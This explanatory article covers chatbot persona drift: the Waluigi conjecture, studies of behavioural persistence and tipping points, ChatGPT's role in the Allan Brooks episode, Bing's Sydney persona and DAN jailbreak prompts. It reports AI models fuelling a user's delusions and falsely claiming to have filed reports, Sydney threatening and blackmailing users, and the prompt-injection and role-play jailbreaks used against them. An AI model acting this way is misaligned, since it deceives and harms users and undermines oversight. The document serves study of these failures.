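The last column approaches 1/2 and never falls below it. However long the conversation, the total probability that B appears is at most 1/2, which is the probability of Waluigi at the start.

When a perfect predictor reads its own output, theMean probability it assigns to each character stays the same. Before the first symbol, the probability of Waluigi is 1/2. With probability 1/4 the symbol is B and the probability of Waluigi rises to 1, and with probability 3/4 it is A and the probability falls to 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so the predictor does not drift towards either character on average. Each conversation still commits to one character as the predictor conditions on its own output, but the share of conversations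 that commit to Waluigi equals his starting probability of 1/2.

### What a limited memory changes

Another reader showed that part of the conjecture still holds because a chatbot's memory is finite. Suppose the model's memory holds only the last ten symbols. Ten A's in a row reduce the probability of Waluigi to 1/1025, but an eleventh A cannot reduce it further, because the first A is no longer in memory. The chance of B therefore stays at 1/2050 or more at every step. The chance of no B in 10,000 steps is under 1%, and a B must come eventually.

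Whether the model then stays with Waluigi depends on how he behaves once exposed. The reader assumed that he would say B from then on, since he has no more reason to pretend. In that case every later window contains a B and Luigi never returns. But if Waluigi keeps choosing A or B with equal chance, he will eventually say ten A's in a row, after 2,046 further symbols on average. The last B then leaves the window and the probability of Waluigi drops back to 1/1025. In the long run, the model would spend about half its time with each character. The limited memory therefore guarantees that Waluigi appears, but he stays only if every later window contains a B.

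This route is far too slow to matter in a chatbot with a window of 128,000 tokens. If each token doubled the odds as in the example, the probability of Waluigi could fall to about 1 in 2^128,000. One participant in the discussion noted that rebels seemed to emerge sooner than the window size would suggest. Another had never seen it happen and suspected that people had selected the quick cases.

Rapid changes need some other cause. A reader suggested that a model may be better at using one large piece of evidence than many small ones, so a long record of loyalty counts for less than it should. The sampling method also matters, since at temperature 0 the software would choose A every time in the example and never B. Most importantly, the no-drift result covers only text that the model generates from its own probabilities, not the user's messages, which can push in the same direction turn after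 turn.

Nardo accepted the mathematics but doubted that the example fitted real chatbots, because training would already have eliminated any Waluigi who slips half the time. Those left would deceive from the start and wait for a particular trigger phrase. Nardo also conceded that a Luigi does not inevitably become a Waluigi, because the conversation can first fall into another state that it almost never leaves, such as endlessly repeating the same word.

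### Why instructions lose their hold

The system prompt is the main evidence for the intended character, and its influence can fade while it is still in the context window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. They proposed attention decay as a contributing cause.

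A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into its processing of the current one. The model has many small units called attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. The weights always add up to 1, so the system prompt and every new message share a fixed total. If a head spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 500 tokens would receive all of it at the start and 17% after eight rounds of 300 tokens each. Trained heads weight tokens unevenly, so the real decline can be slower or faster. To counter it, Li and colleagues proposed changing the attention mechanism to reserve a minimum share for the system prompt.

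Attention decay can explain why a model drifts from the character in its instructions, but not which character it adopts next. Leins and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually lost track of constraints set by the user and went back to the default way of responding they had learned in training. If the recent text already points to another character, self-conditioning could move the model toward that character instead.

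Fading attention to the instructions seems to explain only part of the drift, since repeating them near the end of the text helps less than naming the behaviours to correct. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four language models rated the student's symptoms. Reinserting the full persona description at intervals reduced drift by 35–38% compared with no intervention, and a two-sentence reminder to remember the persona reduced it by 22–27%. Each insertion applied to a single reply and then disappeared, so some drift in between is unsurprising. But short instructions that named the specific behaviours to correct reduced drift by 87%.

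### How much one turn affects the next

If self-conditioning occurs, a behaviour should be more likely in the turn after it appears. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this for refusals, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination (false or nonsensical answers). They gave three open models sequences of similar questions from six datasets, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each pairing of model and dataset.

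They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with two states: the behaviour is present or absent. If P(+|+) is the probability that a present behaviour continues and P(−|−) the probability that an absent one stays absent, the measure of persistence is:

T = P(+|+) + P(−|−)

T is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference and 2 if the model never changes state. The average T over the six datasets was 1.31. Refusal was the most persistent, with T between 1.5 and 1.6 on both of its datasets. On one of them, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time otherwise. Hallucination barely persisted, with T at 1.12 and 1.13.

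In a chain of this kind, the influence of a single turn is multiplied by T − 1 with each further turn. For refusal that factor is about 0.57, so 6% of the influence remains after five turns. For hallucination, less than 2% remains after two. This persistence wears off within a conversation unless something renews it.

The activations showed a similar pattern. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations at the start of replies with and without each behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and at most 14 degrees for hallucination. Across models and datasets, wider angles went with higher persistence (rank correlation 0.78). Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a geometric trap, in which activations that have to turn through a wide angle often stop partway.

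At least some of the persistence has a simpler explanation, which is the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so even a model with no memory would tend to refuse several in a row and then answer several in a row. When they shuffled the questions, the carryover between turns weakened. They take this as a sign that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but it would also have weakened if it came from the similarity of neighboring questions. To separate the two explanations, one can ask each question in a new chat and measure how much persistence remains.

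### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University claim that one can calculate in advance when a conversation will turn bad. They published a formula for this in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*. They had been developing it since the previous year, when *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) traced sudden changes in a model's output to a single attention head.

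The formula uses three lists of numbers, or vectors, taken from the network's activations. C represents the conversation so far. B is the average for a set of good answers, such as "The Earth is round", and D the average for a set of bad ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The dot product of two vectors, which multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, is large when both are long and point the same way. The model leans towards whichever answer has the larger dot product with its current state, so the sign of one number shows which answer comes next:

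x = C · (D − B)

If x is positive, the bad answer comes at once. If x is negative, the model gives a good answer first, and that answer joins the text. After n good answers, the attention head's weighted average is proportional to:

e^(B·C) × C + n × e^(B·B) × B

The exponentials are the attention weights of the original conversation and of each good answer. The output tips when this average leans towards D instead of B. Setting its dot product with D − B to zero and solving for n gives the tipping point:

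n* = [C · (B − D)] / [B · (D − B)] × e^(B·C − B·B)

The numerator is the pull of the original conversation towards good answers. The denominator is the pull of each good answer towards bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first pull is 0.25, the second is 0.1 and both kinds of text receive equal attention. Two good answers have a combined pull of 0.2, which is too weak to overcome the original pull, but three have a combined pull of 0.3, so the model gives three good answers and then a bad one. If good answers pull towards more good answers instead, the denominator is negative and the model never tips into bad answers.

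A good answer can pull towards a bad one only if B·D is larger than B·B, which requires D to be a longer vector than B. Many networks, including GPT-2, rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, which removes much of the difference in length that the delayed case relies on. Johnson and Huo tested this by running their simplified vectors through one complete network layer that included rescaling, with 50 sets of random weights. All 50 versions tipped, after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 in the simple formula. However, the vectors they used already tipped in the simple model, so the test does not measure how often a trained chatbot meets the condition.

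The formula's delayed case also conflicts with the Bayesian account, because good replies should make the good character more probable to an ideal predictor, but in this case they bring the bad reply closer.

### How well the formula predicts

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) asked seven models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each of the 21 combinations of model and question, they used a formula to predict whether bad output would come immediately or after a delay. They were right in 19 of the 21 cases, or in 18 of 19 after they excluded two cases close to the boundary. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports the 18 of 19 figure.

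The formula predicts which of two outcomes will occur, and one of them was much more common. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports an earlier version of the test with six of the models and 18 cases. The formula was right in 16 of them, but always predicting "immediate" would have been right in 13. If each case were an independent guess with that success rate, the chance of getting 16 or more right would be about 9%. The published significance tests assume a success rate of 50%, which makes luck look like a far less likely explanation.

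The prediction of an immediate bad answer also uses the start of that answer, because Johnson and Huo compute the conversation vector after the model has generated the answer's first token. The formula also fails to distinguish some statements from their opposites, because they share most of their words, as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" do.

The seven models range from 124 million to 12 billion parameters and include OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. None of them is a chatbot with a trained Assistant persona. The activations of commercial chatbots are not public, so Johnson and Huo could only compare the formula's general features with other researchers' results on those chatbots. One such study, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that in more than half of their responses, eight of ten chatbots helped users who were planning violent attacks. This shows that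 commercial chatbots can give harmful answers as a conversation escalates, but it does not test a predicted tipping point.

In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), the physicists Huo and Johnson themselves refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head version and derive a version for networks with many layers. In this version, extra layers delay tipping because each one carries more of the original prompt forward. Its main empirical test uses the same 21 cases.

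The best evidence in this work is about how a conversation's history affects a model's answers in general. Johnson and Huo asked a model the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. According to Europa Press, every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other, so the content of the questions alone cannot explain the difference.

They also analysed 207,443 chatbot messages, collected and labelled by researchers at Stanford, from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A chatbot message was more likely to be harmful when a larger fraction of the earlier conversation had been harmful (odds ratio 4.7) or when the user had just sent a harmful message (odds ratio 2.7). The length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

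Johnson and Huo think only their theory predicts the order of these three numbers. But the first ratio describes a change in a proportion and the second a yes-or-no event, so their sizes are hard to compare. Self-conditioning also predicts that earlier harmful content will matter more than the length of the conversation. The lack of a length effect fits somewhat poorly with the formula's delayed case, in which a longer run of good replies should bring the bad one closer. The analysis also cannot separate the chatbot's influence on itself from the influence of a user who keeps returning to the same subject. In other models, activation measurements suggest that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message.

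### Conversations that run for weeks

Laboratory conversations rarely last more than a few dozen turns. But in May 2025 Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for nearly a month, producing a transcript of over a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through it with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It interpreted signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

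The clearest evidence of persistence comes from the end of the episode, after Brooks had realised that the story was false. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally" and, when he questioned this, said it had manually triggered a review. When he asked about progress some hours later, it said it had submitted "multiple critical flags". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do any of these things.

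So the user had abandoned the delusion, but the chatbot went on describing dramatic events that were not happening. Self-conditioning fits this well, since a character who has announced repeated emergencies and claimed to file a report is likely to announce another emergency and stand by the claim. But chatbots also make false claims about their abilities in ordinary conversations. Adler mentions another user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. We can't tell how much the previous month contributed without seeing how the chatbot responds to the same request in a new chat.

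A million words is about ten times what fits in a context window of 128,000 tokens, so by the end ChatGPT could not have been responding to the opening messages directly. The mode must have lasted because each stretch of text led ChatGPT to write the next in the same mode, and because Brooks, who believed the story until near the end, kept supplying new evidence for it. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, tended to flatter users, which would have made it less likely to interrupt the mode by disagreeing.

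Saved memory can make a mode last longer. ChatGPT can store notes about a user and place them in the context window of later chats. Without these notes, a new chat resets the odds between characters to those set by training and the system prompt. A note that the user has made a world-changing discovery shifts those odds before the first message. The note also remains after the conversation behind it has left the window, which prevents the forgetting that would otherwise let the mode fade. Someone who wants a fresh start then has to delete the notes as well as open a new chat. When Brooks reported what had happened, OpenAI's support staff first told him how to change his stored memories and the name ChatGPT called him, which did not address his complaint.

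*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post from September 2025, catalogued "spiral" personas that recurred among different users and were preoccupied with spirals and recursion. Self-conditioning and saved memory cannot explain the resemblance, since neither carries text from one user to another. It must come from something the conversations shared, such as the model's weights or prompts that users copied from one another. The catalogue covers only chats that people chose to publish, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such personas appear, but their resemblance suggests that many different conversations can lead into the same basin.

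## Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing argued with users, threatened several of them and told one that it loved him. Microsoft had designed it as a polite search tool. The persona became known as Sydney. It is unusually well documented because users and journalists published their conversations with it, in one case in full.

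### Early tests and the launch

Sydney began as the codename for a chat feature that Microsoft started testing in India in late 2020. Public tests inside Bing followed in a few countries in 2021, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023). Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, later wrote on Twitter that the first version used an older model called Turing-Megatron, and that his team had gradually upgraded it until it ran on the best model OpenAI had produced.

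On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a tester in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed" and said that reporting it was useless. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found that they resembled those from the following February. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes another forum user who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed, and a customer service representative who did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Parakhin at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this kind, but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

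Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview, which it planned to extend to millions of people within weeks (*Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge*). A day later Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, extracted the chatbot's system prompt by prompt injection (writing a message that leads a model to disregard its developer's instructions). Most of the prompt's rules called the chatbot Sydney. The rules required it to identify as "Bing Search" and not as an assistant, to introduce itself with "This is Bing", and not to disclose the name Sydney. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge on 14 February that the rules were genuine.

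By then users were posting strange conversations. In one, posted on Reddit, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, released in December 2022, had not come out yet. When the user disagreed, it claimed that the user's phone was faulty. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that it also wrote that the user had lost its trust and had "not been a good user".

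The chatbot also threatened people who had written about it. Marvin von Hagen repeated Liu's attack and posted the chatbot's rules on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot for its opinion of him. It searched the web, found the tweet, called him a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality" and added that its rules were "more important than not harming you". It accused an Associated Press reporter, who had covered its behaviour, of committing a murder in the 1990s. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. The chatbot could only write text and search the web, so it could not carry out such threats.

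### Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation

The fullest record comes from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, who talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. He published the whole transcript, including his 61 messages, in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023).

For the first 14 messages the chatbot was mostly cheerful and followed its rules. Roose then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people repress, and encouraged it to be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot replied that it was tired of being controlled by the Bing team and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. He then asked which destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self, and a safety filter deleted two of the answers. When he kept pressing, the chatbot called him pushy and manipulative and told him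 to leave it alone. He apologised, and in its next reply it said it forgave him.

The chatbot declared its love about a dozen messages later. It had asked whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He answered that he trusted and liked it, and it offered to tell him a secret. In reply to his 44th message, it said that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him.

Roose objected that he was happily married, and he repeatedly tried to change the subject. When he suggested films, the chatbot said it wanted to watch romantic ones with him. When he asked which programming languages it knew, it described three and then expressed regret that it did not know the language of love. Thirteen replies in a row ended with the same words: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?"

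Finally he asked for help with buying a rake, and the chatbot gave him ordinary shopping advice. He thanked it, calling it Sydney. It asked whether he wanted to talk about something else, and he replied that he had the feeling the chatbot wanted to. It then said again that it wanted his love.

### Why the chatbot became Sydney

Microsoft published an explanation on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

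Parakhin described the confusion in more detail on Twitter. A fault in how the software labelled the text caused the model to mix up its own messages with the user's. It then continued the pattern of the conversation, so an argument led to more argument, and sometimes it predicted the user's next message instead of answering. This resembles the self-conditioning described earlier, except that the model could also treat a user's angry lines as its own.

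Session length could explain the Roose conversation, in which Sydney revealed its name only after 44 messages. It is a weaker explanation for the threat to von Hagen, which seems to have come soon after a simple question. It also doesn't explain why the conversations turned to grievances and love instead of just becoming incoherent.

The user's tone explains more about the direction of the conversation. Roose's sympathetic questions invited confessions, and many of the chatbot's replies began by repeating his words. It became hostile when he pressed it and friendly when he apologised. But his tone does not explain why the chatbot kept declaring its love, and became no more sceptical itself, while he spent about a dozen messages doubting the declarations, objecting or changing the subject.

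Web search also influenced the chatbot's behavior. Microsoft has confirmed that the model received the top search results along with the user's message, the recent conversation and the system prompt. An article in those results about a vengeful chatbot called Sydney would therefore enter the context window and make a vengeful character more probable. Search contributed to the threat against von Hagen, since the chatbot used it to find his tweet. But if Gupta's transcript is authentic, the hostility appeared months before there was any press coverage to find.

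Outsiders also suspected that the system prompt contributed to the hostility, because it gave the chatbot a secret name and told it not to reveal that name. In fiction, a character with a secret name usually reveals it, and Nardo cited Sydney as evidence that giving a chatbot rules can bring out a character who breaks them. But the leaked prompt may be incomplete, since Parakhin implied that the real one also contained sample conversations.

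In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) gave the leaked prompt to 12 models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked them for children's stories about animals. The prompt made the stories shorter and led to refusals. Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused 59 out of 126 times. They say the prompt cannot recreate the original Sydney even on GPT-4, because the version Microsoft used is no longer available. This suggests that the prompt was not enough by itself to produce Sydney, although a single request for a fable is unlikely to provoke hostility from any model.

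Training best explains why Bing behaved so much worse than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples of Bing's behavior in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) and was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be. He suggested that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models.

In the discussion under Hubinger's post, the writer Gwern proposed that Bing ran on an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues. On this account, Microsoft's model had not been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. A model that only imitates dialogues can continue a quarrel as readily as a polite exchange. The sample dialogues also do not contain the model's own odd replies, so it gets no practice at recovering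 from them, and one odd reply can lead to an odder one. Gwern saw further evidence in Sydney's repetitive sentences, because repetition is common in base models. Milička and Bednářová think badly chosen sampling settings probably caused the repetition.

Holden Karnofsky found Gwern's guess about the training plausible. In his Cold Takes blog post *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk*, he suggested that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own.

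Microsoft later confirmed that the new Bing used GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without further training. As Roach wrote for Digital Trends, later events showed that the warning was justified. Neither company has confirmed that the model lacked RLHF. Gwern considers this settled, but a later New Yorker account mentions RLHF by name.

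Insufficient post-training, whatever the method, would explain why the other influences had such a strong effect. ChatGPT's users also held long conversations and tried to provoke the model, but no comparable persona emerged. A difference in training would also weaken Hubinger's concern about size, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March after months of further fine-tuning, did not become known for such outbursts.

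### The five-turn cap

On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one user message and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft stated in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Parakhin called limiting conversation length "not the best way—just the fastest".

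A cap empties the transcript but leaves the model as it was. Whether this makes a mode rarer depends on when conversations enter it. Let h(t) be the chance that a conversation enters the mode at turn t, if it has not done so before. The chance that it enters within T turns is:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 1% at every turn. A session of 50 turns then has a 39% chance of entering the mode. If the user splits those turns into ten equal sessions, the chance that at least one session enters the mode is also 39%, so the cap only shortens each episode. But if h rises steadily from 0.1% at the first turn to 5% at the fiftieth, the long session has a 73% chance of entering the mode, while the chance that at least one of the ten short sessions does is only 14%. A cap therefore works much better against a mode that builds up over many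 turns, as in Roose's conversation, than against one that a single search result can trigger.

The five-turn cap also cut off many harmless conversations. A spokesperson told Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. About one in ten therefore had 15 or more, which exceeds five turns even if the figure counts both sides' messages. Two days before the cap, Microsoft had welcomed the use of chat for "social entertainment", which often takes more than five turns.

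Many users complained that Bing had become useless, and some said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Parakhin asked on Twitter whether to raise the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and 94% of the 64 people who answered wanted more than that. He explained that longer sessions would need an extra model call to detect changes of topic, which would use scarce computing capacity.

Microsoft soon allowed six turns per session and then eight, with a daily limit of 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*. The session limit eventually reached 30. Around the time of the six-turn limit, Microsoft added a tone selector with "Precise" for short, search-focused answers, "Creative" for longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" in between. Parakhin wrote that the settings differed in their prompts, fine-tuning and RLHF training. Microsoft also instructed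 the chatbot to end conversations in which it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss sentience. With so many changes in a few weeks, outsiders cannot tell how much the cap itself contributed.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI that the company updated in April, presents the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift". It also describes classifiers, models that flag harmful content in users' messages and the chatbot's replies. After a flag, the system may withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. Microsoft also used the system prompt to instruct the model to base its answers on search results, and required users to sign in with a Microsoft account.

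To measure harmful replies, Microsoft had a model play a user in conversations with Bing, following templates that experts had written. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, using guidelines that the team had revised until its labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. Microsoft could then test each change on many conversations, but Parakhin conceded that the simulated user was less creative than real people and "very nice by default".

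In Roose's transcript, the filters deleted three replies, all about destructive acts or hacking, but none of the chatbot's declarations of love. The declarations contained no violence or hate, and each might have looked harmless by itself. They became disturbing because the chatbot kept making them after Roose had asked it to stop.

### Sydney in later models

These measures made Sydney harder to reach but did not remove it. Cristiano Giardina built a website called Bring Sydney Back, which contained instructions in invisible text. When Bing read the page, these instructions overrode the system prompt, and Bing responded as Sydney.

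In February 2024 users circulated prompts that led the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten people and encourage suicide. Many of them recognised Sydney in its replies. Microsoft said that the users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters, and that people using the service as intended would not see such replies. In August 2024 Microsoft removed the selector for the Creative setting, through which users could reportedly still reach the original model.

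By then other models had learned the persona. Gwern had predicted in February 2023 that every article and screenshot about Sydney would help future models learn the character from internet text. About a year and a half later, an update in the same discussion mentioned reports of manipulative, Sydney-like personas in Claude 3 Opus and Copilot, possibly caused by the Bing transcripts. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that the base model of Llama 3.1 405B, which could only have learned Sydney's voice in pretraining, could write a rant about Roose in that voice.

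The study by Milička and Bednářová is more systematic. Each of their 12 models wrote stories for 21 pairs of animals on six topics, such as the coexistence of humans and AI, under three system prompts: the leaked original, an empty prompt, and the words "You are Sydney". This produced 4,536 texts, apart from some refusals.

Given the three-word prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a fable in which a turtle and a hedgehog confess their fears in strings of nearly identical short sentences, much as the original Sydney wrote. Newer models do not have the sampling problems that may have caused this habit in 2023, so Claude was probably imitating Sydney's published texts. But this is a single example, and Milička and Bednářová did not measure hostility or count how often the pattern occurs without the prompt. Given the leaked prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was Claude, not Sydney, and then wrote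 the fable anyway.

A model that can write as Sydney on request does not necessarily drift into the persona during ordinary conversations. There are only scattered reports of such drift in newer models. Developers can try to filter Sydney's transcripts out of their training data, but that would also remove text from which a model learns what Sydney was.

### Whether Sydney was an attractor state

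Conversations reached Sydney from varied starting points, including a question about a film, a user's question about himself and a discussion of Jung. However, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, found that other people's prompts never seemed to work for him, and he succeeded only when he followed up von Hagen's tweet. We can't estimate how often any of these openings led to Sydney, because people had little reason to publish ordinary conversations. Conversations on many subjects could apparently lead to Sydney, but the probability from any one opening may have been low.

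The evidence that the persona persisted is mixed. In Roose's conversation the hostility ended as soon as he apologised. In the Avatar quarrel the user kept arguing, which may have kept the chatbot hostile. The declarations of love lasted much longer and continued against the user's wishes, but the messages that led to them may still have been in the context window. Microsoft has not published how much of the conversation the model received.

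The Sydney persona returned after Roose changed the subject. When he asked about films and programming languages, the chatbot discussed each subject and then returned to its love for him in the same reply. His request for help buying a rake provides weaker evidence, because the chatbot stayed on topic for two replies and returned to love only after Roose hinted that it wanted to talk about something else. A proper test would restart the conversation many times from the rake advice, with and without the hint, but the original model is no longer available to outside researchers.

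## "Do anything now" and other jailbreak personas

In the same weeks that Sydney was appearing in Bing, ChatGPT users were deliberately asking the model to play a character. A jailbreak persona is a character that a user asks a model to play so that it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. The best-known is DAN, short for "do anything now". The word "jailbreak" comes from getting around the restrictions on iPhones to add apps (Fortune, 2023).

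### A character in many versions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and DAN appeared on Reddit about two weeks later. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) attributes it to a 22-year-old student who gave only his first name, Walker. Know Your Meme attributes the first guide, dated 15 December, to a different Reddit account. Other users were already making deliberately evil versions of ChatGPT, but Walker said in *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) that he meant his to be a neutral chatbot without preset restrictions.

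DAN was boastful and sure of itself. It blamed the CIA for the assassination of John F. Kennedy, said it wanted to become a real person and predicted to the minute when runaway AI would arrive. One version answered 1 + 1 correctly and added an insult. DAN also endorsed violence and discrimination. Tangermann reports in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* that the creator of a later version found it made up facts more often than ordinary ChatGPT.

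Within days of Walker's post, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even while playing DAN. They rewrote the prompt until it worked again and numbered the versions. Version 3.0 came out on 9 January 2023, and version 5.0, which put far more pressure on the model to stay in role, went viral after 4 February. Its author soon reported that ChatGPT seemed less immersed in the part. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes a reporter's attempt that month, in which ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but turned down two requests "even as DAN".

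Users assumed that OpenAI was blocking each version as it spread. The company declined to comment on DAN, though its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Some prompts may have failed by chance, since the same prompt can produce a different reply each time.

### Why a role changes the answer

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first is competing objectives, of which the paper gives DAN as an example. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. Training rewards the model for following instructions, including a detailed request to play a character. Once a reply has begun in the voice of someone who ignores all rules, a polite refusal would be an unlikely continuation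 of the text.

The second weakness is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with unusual text formats, but it may apply to characters too, because a model can write many characters but learns to refuse mainly as the Assistant. In the notation used earlier for a prediction as a sum over characters, the chance of a refusal is:

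p(refusal | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(refusal | x, c)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the Assistant refuses a certain request 98% of the time and DAN refuses it 5% of the time. If the prompt makes it 80% likely that DAN is speaking, the refusal rate drops to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 5%, or about 24%. A developer can raise the rate by making the model less likely to take the role, or by training it to refuse within the role. Vice received a reply in which DAN declined, which looks like the second approach.

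The model still seems to keep track of what the user is asking for. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared the activations of open models on harmful requests and on harmless ones with similar wording. Under role play, the difference stayed strong at the request but was much weaker where the answer begins.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve the problem of competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train for. They also expect a safety measure to fail if it is less sophisticated than the model it protects.

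### Jailbreak prompts in the wild

DAN was one of many such prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts. Most posted only one, but 28 kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

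Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreak prompts by edit distance into 131 families. The 11 families with nine or more prompts circulated for 208 days on average, and the smaller families for 42 days. DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widely spread family, which users shared from January to October 2023. One highly effective prompt had been online for 240 days, a figure often quoted from the paper, but this does not show that the prompt worked for all that time.

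To measure how well the prompts worked, the team took five from each of the 11 large families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and gave every combination to each of six models five times. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question.

| Model | Success with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
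| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the questions included topics such as legal advice and political lobbying, which most of the models usually answered. GPT-3.5 usually refused questions about illegal activity, and the average jailbreak raised the success rate on those from 5% to 52%.

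Dolly, an open model that had not been through RLHF, rarely refused anything, and the average jailbreak raised its compliance rate by about one percentage point. This fits the idea of competing objectives, since a role had few refusals to override.

Shen and colleagues also ran the same prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. The most effective prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. Press reports described a faster decline, with DAN prompts failing within days, but Reddit users were judging the live ChatGPT site by a few attempts of their own, whereas the study used fixed versions of the model and included prompts that people wrote later in the year.

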